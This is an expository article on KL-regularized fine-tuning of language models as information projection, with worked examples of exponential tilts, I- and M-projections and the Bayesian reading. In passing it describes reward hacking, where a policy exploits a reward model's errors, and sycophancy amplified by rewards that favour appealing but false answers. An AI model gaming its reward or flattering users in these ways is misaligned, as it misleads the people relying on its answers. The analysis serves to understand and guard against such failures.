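# KL-regularized fine-tuning as information projection, and what it preserves

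## What are the KL penalty and information projection?

KL-regularized fine-tuning trains a language model further after its main training. The goal is to maximize a reward, which is a numerical score for the quality of the model's outputs, minus a penalty that grows as those outputs become less like the starting model's. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An information projection is the member of a given set of distributions that is closest, in KL divergence, to a starting distribution. The ideal result of KL-regularized fine-tuning is an information projection of the starting model. Known results about such projections can therefore be used to predict what fine-tuning keeps and what it changes.

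### Language models and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y = (y_1, …, y_n) gives the probability of the whole response:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

A model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated OpenAI's GPT-2 this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which reported some of the first experiments on the subject. They called the distribution a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. We write π for the policy being trained and π0 for the base model, which is the model before the fine-tuning stage in question. Developers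 usually fine-tune a model in several stages, so the base model of one stage is often the product of the stage before.

The simplest stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses, often written by people, and adjust the model's parameters to maximize the log-probability of those responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began with SFT on Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries. They noted that maximum likelihood doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

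An alternative is to have people judge the model's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful. Stiennon and colleagues accordingly showed paid labelers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They then trained a reward model on the answers: a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r(x, y). The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

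P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted probability that a response is preferred is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)) over the collected comparisons. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, and the zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Ziegler and colleagues, whose labelers picked the best of four responses, used the natural extension of the formula to four options and rescaled the rewards to mean 0 and variance 1.

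Reinforcement learning then uses the reward to change the policy. Training is usually on-policy, meaning that the algorithm samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores responses with a reward model like the one just described. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the reward model, with r equal to 1 if the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This variant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

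### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence is the average of log p/q over outcomes drawn from p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if p gives some probability to an outcome that q excludes.

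The order of the two arguments matters. Let p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1) be two distributions over a pair of outcomes. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats

KL(q‖p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats

The second outcome is five times rarer under q than under p, so it has weight 0.5 in an average over p but only 0.1 in an average over q. The gap between the two divergences widens as q becomes more lopsided. At q = (0.999, 0.001), KL(p‖q) is 2.76 nats and KL(q‖p) is 0.685. As the second probability falls to zero, KL(p‖q) grows without limit, whereas KL(q‖p) never exceeds log 2, about 0.693.

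In fine-tuning, the reverse KL, KL(π‖π0), averages over the trained policy's outputs, and the forward KL, KL(π0‖π), averages over the base model's. The same naming applies when π is compared with a target it should approach, so KL(π‖target) is reverse and KL(target‖π) is forward. If p in the example above is a base model with two equally likely responses and q is a policy that has nearly stopped giving one of them, the reverse KL is modest and the forward KL is very large. The reverse KL becomes large when a policy starts to produce text that the base model almost never produced.

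SFT minimizes the forward KL, KL(data‖π). Its loss, the average of −log π(y | x) over a dataset, equals this KL plus the entropy of the data. Since the entropy does not depend on π, minimizing the loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL. Lambert explains this in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training.

### The penalized objective

For a single prompt, KL-regularized fine-tuning looks for the policy that maximizes

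E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0)

and training averages this quantity over many prompts. The first term is the expected reward of responses drawn from π. The second is the reverse KL from the base model, multiplied by a positive number β that sets the strength of the penalty. RLHF and RLVR share this form; as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, they differ only in where r comes from. The policy that maximizes the expression exactly is the exponential tilt π_β, the base model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the total rescaled to one.

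The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence between the policy and the base model, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the base model. Doubling both the rewards and β doesn't change the optimal policy, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

In an actual training run the penalty enters response by response. Ziegler and colleagues, and Stiennon and colleagues after them, replaced the reward with

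R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π0(y | x)]

If training has made a response ten times as probable as under the base model, the penalty subtracts β log 10, or about 2.3β, from its reward. A response that has become less probable gets a bonus. Over the policy's own samples, the deductions outweigh the bonuses, and the average net deduction is exactly β KL(π‖π0). The log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so programs can split the deduction among the tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, which applies each token's share of the penalty at that token and adds the reward model's score only at the end.

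The original reasons for the penalty were practical. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books, using as the reward a classifier's log odds that the text was positive. The classifier had been trained on Amazon reviews. This reward doesn't require the text to make sense, and they expected unconstrained optimization to produce incoherent continuations. Rewards from labelers and classifiers covered style, while the penalty kept the text fluent and on topic by keeping the policy close to the base model. In the experiment, policies that could move further from the base model reached higher reward but wrote less natural text.

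A second reason for the penalty is that the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of responses, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. This is reward hacking, in which a proxy reward rises without any rise in the quality it stands for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the penalty as confining the policy to the region where the reward model had training data and the base model is known to write acceptably. Stiennon and colleagues gave the same reason and added that the penalty acts as a bonus for entropy (the spread of a distribution), which deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Developers have also hoped that a model kept close to its base will retain skills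 that the new reward does not measure.

Practitioners set the strength of the penalty, β, in different ways. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could finish at quite different distances from the base model, so for some experiments they chose a target value of KL(π‖π0) and adjusted β automatically. They raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. According to Lambert, developers later returned to a small fixed β, and many RLVR recipes now have no penalty at all, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He reasons that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models are. When he and his colleagues trained TMax, a model that operates a computer through its command line, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they set β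 to zero.

### I-projection and M-projection

The I-projection of a distribution p onto a set of distributions is the member q of the set that minimizes KL(q‖p). The M-projection is the member that minimizes the forward KL, KL(p‖q). The letters stand for "information" and "moment". SFT is a familiar example of M-projection, because it searches for the distribution closest to the data in forward KL among those the network can represent.

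Terminology in this area is inconsistent. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) follows an established usage in information theory and calls the M-projection the "reverse I-projection", although machine-learning authors call the KL it minimizes the "forward" KL. Studies of fine-tuning also differ in which KL they measure. The usual penalty is KL(π‖π0), but *RL's Razor*, as Lambert reports it, relates forgetting to KL(π0‖π). It is safest to check which distribution comes first, because the KL is an average over that distribution.

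Imre Csiszár developed most of the geometry of I-projections. In *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, Csiszár (1975) recast a minimization problem that statisticians already knew as the projection of a point onto a convex set, which is a set that contains every mixture of any two of its members. He proved that an I-projection exists whenever the set is convex, contains its limit points and has at least one member at finite divergence from p. Convexity also ensures that there is only one. I-projections have long had everyday uses. Shi and Estep (2026), in *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, trace one of them to survey statistics, where researchers reweight a sample that has too many people from some groups and too few from others until its proportions match the census.

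The sets that matter most for fine-tuning are linear families. A linear family is the set of all distributions q that give some quantity f the same average, E_q[f] = a. It can also fix the averages of several quantities at once. Any mixture of two members is also a member, and so is any other point on the line through them, as long as no probability is negative.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt, containing zero, one and two worked examples. Let p be the base model. All distributions that average 1.2 examples per response form a linear family, which includes both q and s in the table.

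| Distribution | No example | One example | Two examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| q | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| s | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The I-projection of p onto this family is q, at a divergence KL(q‖p) of 0.1386 nats. The other member, s, lies further off, with KL(s‖p) = 0.2332. The divergence between the two members, KL(s‖q), is 0.0946, and 0.1386 + 0.0946 = 0.2332. The sum is no accident. If q is the I-projection of p onto a linear family, then for every member s of that family

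KL(s‖p) = KL(s‖q) + KL(q‖p)

This is the Pythagorean identity. Csiszar proved it for linear families defined by a finite number of averages, provided the projection exists. However, he also constructed a family with infinitely many constraints for which the two sides differ.

The proof is short in a case like this one, where q is p multiplied by a factor exp(λf) and rescaled. (In the table λ is log 2, which doubles the weight of a response for each example it contains.) Subtracting the two divergences from s leaves

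KL(s‖p) − KL(s‖q) = Σ_y s(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

and log [q(y) / p(y)] is λf(y) minus a constant. The right-hand side therefore depends on s only through its average of f. Every member of the family has the same average, so every member gives the same value, and putting s = q shows that this value is KL(q‖p).

The identity explains the word "projection". In ordinary geometry, the projection of a point p onto a plane is the foot q of the perpendicular dropped from p. Any other point s in the plane forms a right triangle with p and q, so the squared distance from s to p is the squared distance from s to q plus the squared distance from q to p. The identity has the same form, with KL divergence in place of squared distance and the linear family in place of the plane. It splits the divergence of any member s from p into KL(q‖p), which is the same for every distribution with the required average,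 and an excess KL(s‖q), which depends on s. Since the excess is zero for s = q and positive for every other s, q is the member closest to p.

The analogy has limits because, as Csiszar stressed, the divergence is not a true distance. It is not symmetric, and the divergences through an intermediate distribution can add up to less than the direct divergence. Suppose the requirement is an average of *at least* 1.2 examples. The permitted distributions then form a convex set that is not a linear family. The I-projection of p is still q, but the equality becomes an inequality, with KL(s‖p) at least as large as KL(s‖q) + KL(q‖p). For a policy s that always gives two examples, KL(s‖p) is 1.609 nats, while KL(s‖q) + KL(q‖p) is 0.916 + 0.139 = 1.055 nats. Squared distances behave the same way when the angle at q is obtuse.

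The factor exp(λf) leads to the last of the definitions. The exponential family through p with quantity f is the set of distributions

q_λ(y) = p(y) exp(λf(y)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 the formula returns p itself. As λ rises, the distribution moves along a curve toward outcomes with larger f, and its average of f rises steadily. The curve thus meets each linear family for f in at most one point, and that point is the I-projection of p onto the family. Only an average at the very edge of what is possible, such as exactly two examples every time, lies beyond the reach of any finite λ.

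Both kinds of projection give the same distribution, q. For any member s of the linear family, the M-projection of s onto the exponential curve is the point q_λ that minimizes KL(s‖q_λ). This point is again q, where the average of f matches that of s. Dymetman derives both results from a single identity. In the table, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is both the distribution with average 1.2 that diverges least from p and the maximum-likelihood fit of the curve to data with the proportions of s.

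## In what sense is KL-regularized fine-tuning a projection?

KL-regularized fine-tuning involves two projections that are easy to confuse. The first maps the base model to the nearest distribution with a required average reward, which is the exponential tilt. The second maps the tilt to the nearest distribution that the network can represent.

### Deriving the optimum

Let J(π) stand for the penalized objective on a single prompt:

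J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0)

Both terms are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The sum would be a KL divergence if the denominators added up to one. They add up to

Z = Σ_y π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

and dividing by Z turns them into a probability distribution, the exponential tilt:

π_β(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Writing the denominator as Z π_β(y) and moving log Z out of the sum leaves

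J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π_β. The tilt π_β is therefore the only optimum, and the objective's value there is β log Z. The argument requires a finite Z, which is guaranteed if the reward is bounded above.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) gave this proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, and noted that Ziegler and colleagues had stated the optimum without deriving it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* finds the same optimum by setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. The identity also shows that any policy falls short of the best possible value by exactly β times its reverse KL from the tilt. Direct preference optimization, which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model,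 starts from the formula for the tilt.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses a small example with five possible outputs, to which the base model gives probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three outputs are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0, so the base model is correct half the time.

At β = 0.5, the factor exp(1/β) is e², about 7.39, and Z is 0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 = 4.19. Tilting multiplies the probability of each correct output by 7.39/4.19 = 1.76 and that of each incorrect output by 1/4.19 = 0.24. The success rate rises to 0.881, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.328 nats. The objective is 0.881 − 0.5 × 0.328 = 0.717, which equals β log Z. A policy that always gives the first output succeeds every time, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.303 nats, so its objective is −0.151, lower than the base model's 0.5.

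| β | Correct outputs | Each incorrect output | Success rate | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base model) | 0.100, 0.220, 0.180 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.146, 0.322, 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.176, 0.388, 0.317 | 0.060 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| 0.25 | 0.196, 0.432, 0.354 | 0.009 | 0.982 | 0.603 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0.200, 0.440, 0.360 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |

With a reward of 0 or 1, tilting multiplies the base model's odds of success by exp(1/β). If A is the base model's success rate and μ is the tilted model's, the tilted model's KL divergence from the base model is μ log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − A)).

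### From the base model to a required reward

The tilt belongs to the exponential family through the base model, with the reward as f and λ = 1/β. It is therefore the I-projection of the base model onto the linear family of distributions with the same average reward as the tilt. In the example, the tilt at β = 0.5 succeeds 88.1% of the time, and of all distributions with that success rate, it is the closest to the base model in reverse KL.

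The number 1/β is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimizing one quantity while holding another fixed. To minimize KL(q‖π0) subject to E_q[r] = a, one minimizes

KL(q‖π0) − λ (E_q[r] − a)

Multiplying this by −1/λ gives the penalized objective with β = 1/λ, plus a constant. The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the minimum KL divergence rises as the required expected reward increases. At β = 0.5 the rate is 2 nats per unit of reward, so raising the success rate from 88.1% to 89.1% adds about 0.02 nats.

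The same optimum solves the reverse problem of maximizing reward within a fixed KL budget. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) formulates alignment this way, with a budget proportional to response length. In the five-output example, a budget of 0.328 nats allows a success rate of at most 0.881. Ziegler and colleagues' automatic adjustment of β in effect searches for the multiplier that matches a chosen budget. According to Lambert, their controller capped the relative error at 20% and multiplied it by 0.1, so β changed by at most 2% per update.

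Most training runs fix β and don't set the average reward in advance. The set onto which the base model is projected then depends on β, the reward and the base model. Dymetman calculates that a target success rate of 90% requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.455 if it succeeds half the time. If it already succeeds 90% of the time, β must be infinite. He recommends thinking in terms of the target success rate, which has the same meaning for every base model. A single β also has different effects on different prompts. At β = 0.5, the ideal success rate is 88% on a prompt where the base model succeeds 50% of the time, but only 7% on one where it succeeds 1% of the time.

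By the Pythagorean identity, the KL divergence from the base model of any other policy with the same average reward equals the tilt's divergence from the base model plus the policy's divergence from the tilt. Suppose a policy also succeeds 88.1% of the time, but always gives the second output when it succeeds, and gives each of the two incorrect outputs as often as the tilt does. Its divergence from the base model is 1.051 nats, which is 0.723 more than the minimum of 0.328 for this success rate. The excess comes from never giving the other two correct outputs, which does not increase the average reward.

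### Choosing the average directly

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) first specified the average that each chosen feature of the text should have. They then defined the target as the distribution with those averages that is closest to the base model. Their geometric account of the target included the Pythagorean identity.

In one experiment, the base model was a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, and the researchers wanted 50%. The feature equals 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, so the target distribution multiplies the base model's probability of each biography of a woman by exp(λ), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. To find λ, the researchers sampled texts from the base model, weighted them by the exponential factor, and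 adjusted λ until the weighted average of the feature was close to 0.5. For a single yes-or-no feature, the exact λ is the target log odds minus the base log odds, here about 2.53. This multiplies the odds of a biography being about a woman by 12.5, and the KL divergence of the target from the base model is 0.65 nats.

They then trained a network toward this target by minimizing the forward KL. The trained model wrote about women in roughly 36% of its biographies, below the goal of 50%. Both steps could introduce error, because the researchers stopped adjusting λ once the estimated average was within 0.1 of the goal, and the network could only approximate the resulting target. In another experiment they set four averages at once, with goals of 40% scientists, 40% artists, 10% businesspeople and 10% athletes. Scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20% and artists from about 10% to 32%. Athletes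 fell from 19.5% to 12%, and businesspeople ended near 10%.

The requirement that half of all biographies be about women applies to the whole collection, so no single biography can meet or violate it. Korbak and colleagues therefore argued that ordinary reward maximization, which scores one text at a time, cannot express it. They also described β as "without a clear meaning". But with a KL penalty, a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman has the same ideal optimum, provided that β is 1/2.53, or about 0.40. In practice, Khalifa and colleagues chose the percentage and solved for the multiplier, whereas a developer who chooses β finds out the percentage afterward.

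### The filtered model

As β falls toward zero, the tilt in the five-output example approaches (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). This limit is the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on success. You can sample from it by drawing outputs from the base model and discarding the incorrect ones.

The filtered model is also an I-projection. If A is the base model's success rate and π* the filtered model, then π0(y) = A π*(y) for every correct output. Any policy q that is always correct therefore satisfies

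KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖π*) + log(1/A)

The last term is the same for all such policies, so π* is the closest to the base model, with a KL divergence of log(1/A). In the example, this minimum is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The policy that always gives the first output has a divergence of 2.303 nats, which is 1.609 more than the minimum. For a base model that succeeds 1% of the time, the minimum would be log 100, or 4.6 nats.

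Without a penalty, the objective doesn't favor the filtered model, because every policy that is always correct gets a reward of exactly 1, whether it spreads its probability over three outputs or repeats one of them. Any positive β breaks the tie in favor of the filtered model, which has the lowest KL penalty among these policies. The optimum over all distributions is still the tilt, which approaches the filtered model as β goes to 0.

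Dymetman shows that this convergence depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The forward KL from the filtered model, KL(π*‖π_β), is 0.127 nats at β = 0.5 and falls to zero as β approaches zero. The reverse KL, KL(π_β‖π*), is infinite at every positive β, because the tilt always gives incorrect outputs some probability and the filtered model gives them none. Ordinary language models also give every output some probability, so the forward KL is a usable training objective but the reverse KL is not.

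### From the tilt to the network

A real network can represent only some distributions over responses. Since J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β) for every policy, the best policy the network can represent is the one closest to the tilt π_β in reverse KL. This is also an I-projection, but it projects the tilt instead of the base model, and it projects onto a different set, the policies the network can represent.

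The distributions a network can represent usually do not form a convex set, let alone a linear family, because a mixture of two of them may not correspond to any setting of the parameters. So several policies may be equally close to the tilt, and the Pythagorean identity may fail.

Extending the five-output example shows the effect of such a limit. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the correct third output from the incorrect fourth, and must keep their probabilities in the base model's ratio of 18 to 25. At β = 0.5 the best policy it can represent is about (0.205, 0.451, 0.115, 0.160, 0.069). The success rate is 0.771 instead of 0.881, and the objective is 0.642 instead of 0.717. The third output, though correct, is less likely than under the base model because the network cannot raise its probability without also raising the fourth's.

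Other training methods, such as reward-weighted SFT, project the tilt differently. In reward-weighted SFT, developers sample responses from the base model and fit the network to them by maximum likelihood, weighting each response by exp(r/β). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* proves that this minimizes KL(π_β‖π), which makes it an M-projection of the tilt onto the distributions the network can represent. If the network can represent the tilt, both projections give the same answer. Under the restriction just described, they differ, and the M-projection has a success rate of only 0.721.

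The choice of β also affects which imperfect policy has the higher objective. Dymetman compares two policies for the original five outputs. One succeeds 93% of the time, and moving 7% of its probability would make it identical to the filtered model. The other succeeds 98% of the time, but it gives the third output 88% of the time, and 54% of its probability would have to move. The second policy has the higher objective only when β is below about 0.064. A network that cannot represent the filtered model may therefore end up far from it when β is small.

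### KL control and the Bayesian reading

The exponential tilt appeared in control theory before anyone applied it to language models. In 2007, Emanuel Todorov introduced a class of control problems that penalizes steering a system by the KL divergence between its controlled and uncontrolled behavior. The optimal controller is an exponential tilt of the uncontrolled behavior. Hilbert Kappen had independently reached related results in 2005. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) rewrote Todorov's problems as minimizing a KL divergence. Finding the best control then becomes probabilistic inference, and approximate inference methods can handle cases too complex for exact computation. Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied KL control to models that generate melodies and molecules in 2017, two years before Ziegler and colleagues used it on GPT-2.

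Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted the tilt as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. Here the base model π0 is the prior, and the reward supplies the likelihood, exp(r/β). Training a network toward the tilt in reverse KL is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest member of a manageable family of distributions.

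In the five-output example, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the tilt unchanged and puts exp(r/β) between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. At β = 0.5, this probability is 1 for a correct output and 0.135 for an incorrect one. The tilt is then the Bayesian posterior over outputs, given the evidence that the output passed a test that correct outputs always pass and incorrect ones pass 13.5% of the time. Lowering β makes incorrect outputs less likely to pass. As β approaches 0, their chance of passing goes to zero and the posterior becomes the filtered model.

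Korbak and colleagues used this reading to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Pure reward maximization puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie, even with perfect exploration and a reward that captures human preferences exactly. They argued that nobody would want a model that produces only one text, however good. They also noted that reward maximization without a KL term degrades a model, whereas the method of Khalifa and colleagues works well without being reinforcement learning in the usual sense. They concluded that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes a divergence.

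The Bayesian reading separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A fine-tuned model can fall short because the target poorly represented what people wanted, or because training did not get close enough to the target. In principle, a developer could examine the target before fine-tuning by filtering or reweighting samples from the base model.

### Objections to the Bayesian reading

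In online discussion of the paper, several critics accepted the mathematics but disputed its significance. One argued that a model should often give only the answer that appears best given the available information. If users want ten different drafts, the reward should measure variety directly, for instance by rewarding an answer for solving a problem that earlier answers did not. On this view, staying close to web text is a shortcut, but the penalty is still useful because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Another critic noted that in a maze, finding the shortest path is better than spreading probability over several good ones.

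The paper's first author replied that text written by people contains knowledge, reasoning and values worth keeping for their own sake. He added that no reward model is perfect and a Bayesian would not trust one blindly. If web text is already close to what people want, learning a modest correction to it is easier than learning good behavior from scratch, and the reward model needs to be accurate only on similar text. Another participant defended the Bayesian reading for models meant to predict the world, because the feedback then selects a particular conditional distribution from what the model has already learned.

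Another objection was that the penalty may be unnecessary. With only a little optimization, any method that raises the reward while limiting how far the policy moves should work, and some algorithms already limit the size of each update. The author agreed this was plausible but regarded such limits as implicit KL penalties, under which training still updates a prior.

Critics also asked about models that take actions, such as querying a search engine or talking with a person. The author answered that such a policy is a separate distribution for each situation, and that settling on the best action in each is arguably what reinforcement learning should do. He thought the disagreement was about whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. For a decision-maker, closeness to the base model may be valuable only as a means to an end.

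These replies narrow the claim. Bayes' rule gives the optimum for a given prior, reward and β, but whether that optimum is desirable depends on how much useful information the base model contains that the reward omits. There is little reason to preserve the base model's behavior in the maze, where the reward is complete, but much more when the reward model is trained on a limited set of human comparisons.

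### What the projection adds

The projection reading leads to the same formula as the Bayesian one, but it also provides a standard of comparison for any policy, however it was trained. A model trained without a KL penalty has no obvious Bayesian interpretation, because its objective included no prior. It still has an average reward, and if some tilt of the base model has the same average, the model's excess divergence is well defined. Two models with the same average reward can then be compared by their excess divergence, which measures how much each changed beyond what that reward required. The projection reading doesn't settle whether closeness to the base model is worth having.

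The geometry may also help explain a pattern that Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained by their account. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that reward during RLHF rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π0). Near the base model, raising the average reward by g requires a divergence of at least about g²/(2v), where v is the variance of the reward under the base model. Exact tilts achieve this minimum, so their reward gain near the base model is approximately √(2v · KL). In the five-output example, v is 0.25, and the approximation predicts a divergence of 0.107 nats for the tilt at β = 1, compared with the true 0.111. If the rewards of the base model's outputs are normally distributed, the square-root relationship is exact at every distance. This explains the pattern in actual training only to the extent that the policies stay close to the curve of tilts.

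## What does an exact projection leave unchanged?

The exponential tilt multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β)/Z. This factor depends on the response only through its reward, so the tilt doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses with the same reward. Everything that an exact projection preserves follows from this.

### What the tilt preserves

If two responses y and y′ to the same prompt have equal rewards, the factor cancels from their ratio:

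π_β(y) / π_β(y′) = π0(y) / π0(y′)

In the five-output example, the second output is 2.2 times as probable as the first both under the base model (0.22 against 0.10) and at β = 0.5 (0.388 against 0.176). The tilt never changes the relative probabilities of correct outputs, which is relevant to mode collapse.

The same cancellation works for whole groups of responses. Let P0(ρ) be the base model's probability of giving a response with reward ρ. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all such responses gives

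P_β(ρ) = P0(ρ) exp(ρ/β) / Z

Dividing π_β(y) by P_β(ρ) removes the exponential factor and Z, which leaves π_β(y | r = ρ) = π0(y | r = ρ). Among responses with a given reward, the tilt therefore has the same mix of lengths, methods and phrasings as the base model. You could sample from the tilt by drawing a reward ρ from P_β and then drawing a response from π0(y | r = ρ).

This result is stronger when more responses share a reward. A correctness check has only two values, so the tilt preserves the relative probabilities of all correct solutions, and likewise of all incorrect ones. A reward model gives almost every response its own score, so the result applies exactly to few pairs of responses. Two responses with different rewards keep roughly the same probability ratio only if the gap in reward is small compared with β. At β = 0.05, a gap of 0.1 changes the ratio by a factor of e², or about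 7.4.

The set of possible responses also stays the same. Since exp(r/β) is positive and finite, the tilt gives a response zero probability only if the base model does. Language models give every response some probability, so a limit on the size of the change is more informative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and a response's probability can rise or fall by at most a factor of exp(1/β). That factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Its size affects whether training can bring out new skills.

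These results simplify the KL cost. The log ratio of π_β to π0 is r/β − log Z, which is the same for all responses with the same reward, so averaging it over responses amounts to averaging it over rewards:

KL(π_β‖π0) = Σ_ρ P_β(ρ) log [P_β(ρ) / P0(ρ)]

The tilted policy's KL divergence from the base model equals the divergence between their reward distributions. In the five-output example at β = 0.5, these distributions are (0.881, 0.119) and (0.5, 0.5), and their divergence is 0.328 nats, as before. For any other policy, the KL has a second term, the average divergence from the base model among responses with the same reward. For the policy that always gave the second output when it succeeded, this term is 0.881 × log(1/0.44) = 0.723 nats, because that policy replaces the base model's mix of correct outputs with a single one.

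*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses a similar reduction for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities from the base model, the KL divergence from the base model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. In the example, choosing the better of two outputs, with ties broken at random, gives the correct outputs probabilities of 0.15, 0.33 and 0.27. These are in the same proportions as in the base model, and the KL divergence is 0.131 nats, below the bound of 0.193.

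### How averages move

Let f be any number that can be computed from a response, such as its length, or 1 if it contains an apology and 0 if not. With λ = 1/β, as before, the average of f changes at the rate

d E_λ[f] / dλ = Cov_λ(f, r)

where the covariance is taken under the current tilt. To prove this, differentiate log π_λ(y) = log π0(y) + λr(y) − log Z. The derivative of log Z is the average reward E_λ[r], so each probability π_λ(y) changes at the rate π_λ(y)(r(y) − E_λ[r]). Multiplying by f(y) and summing gives E_λ[fr] − E_λ[f]E_λ[r], which is the covariance. When f is the reward itself, the covariance is the variance of the reward, a case Dymetman states for any bounded reward.

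Let f be 1 for the second output in the example and 0 for the others. At λ = 0, the covariance is 0.22 − 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11. By λ = 2, the output's probability has risen from 0.22 to 0.388. It would have reached 0.44 at the initial rate of 0.11 per unit of λ, but the covariance falls to 0.046 as incorrect outputs lose probability.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for the total change that requires only the base model:

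E_β[f] − E_0[f] = Cov_0(f, exp(r/β)) / Z

For the second output at β = 0.5, the covariance is 0.703 and Z is 4.19, so the change is 0.703 / 4.19 ≈ 0.168, from 0.22 to 0.388.

The projection therefore preserves a feature such as style, expressed confidence or factual accuracy only to the extent that the feature is uncorrelated with the reward. The KL penalty doesn't account for how valuable a feature is. If false but appealing answers receive higher rewards than true ones, the distribution closest to the original model that achieves the required reward is less accurate than the original.

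Only the correlation among responses to the same prompt matters, because the tilt reweights each prompt's responses separately. Suppose hard questions get long answers and low rewards. Length and reward are then negatively correlated across the dataset, but the tilt shortens answers only if shorter answers *to the same question* tend to score higher.

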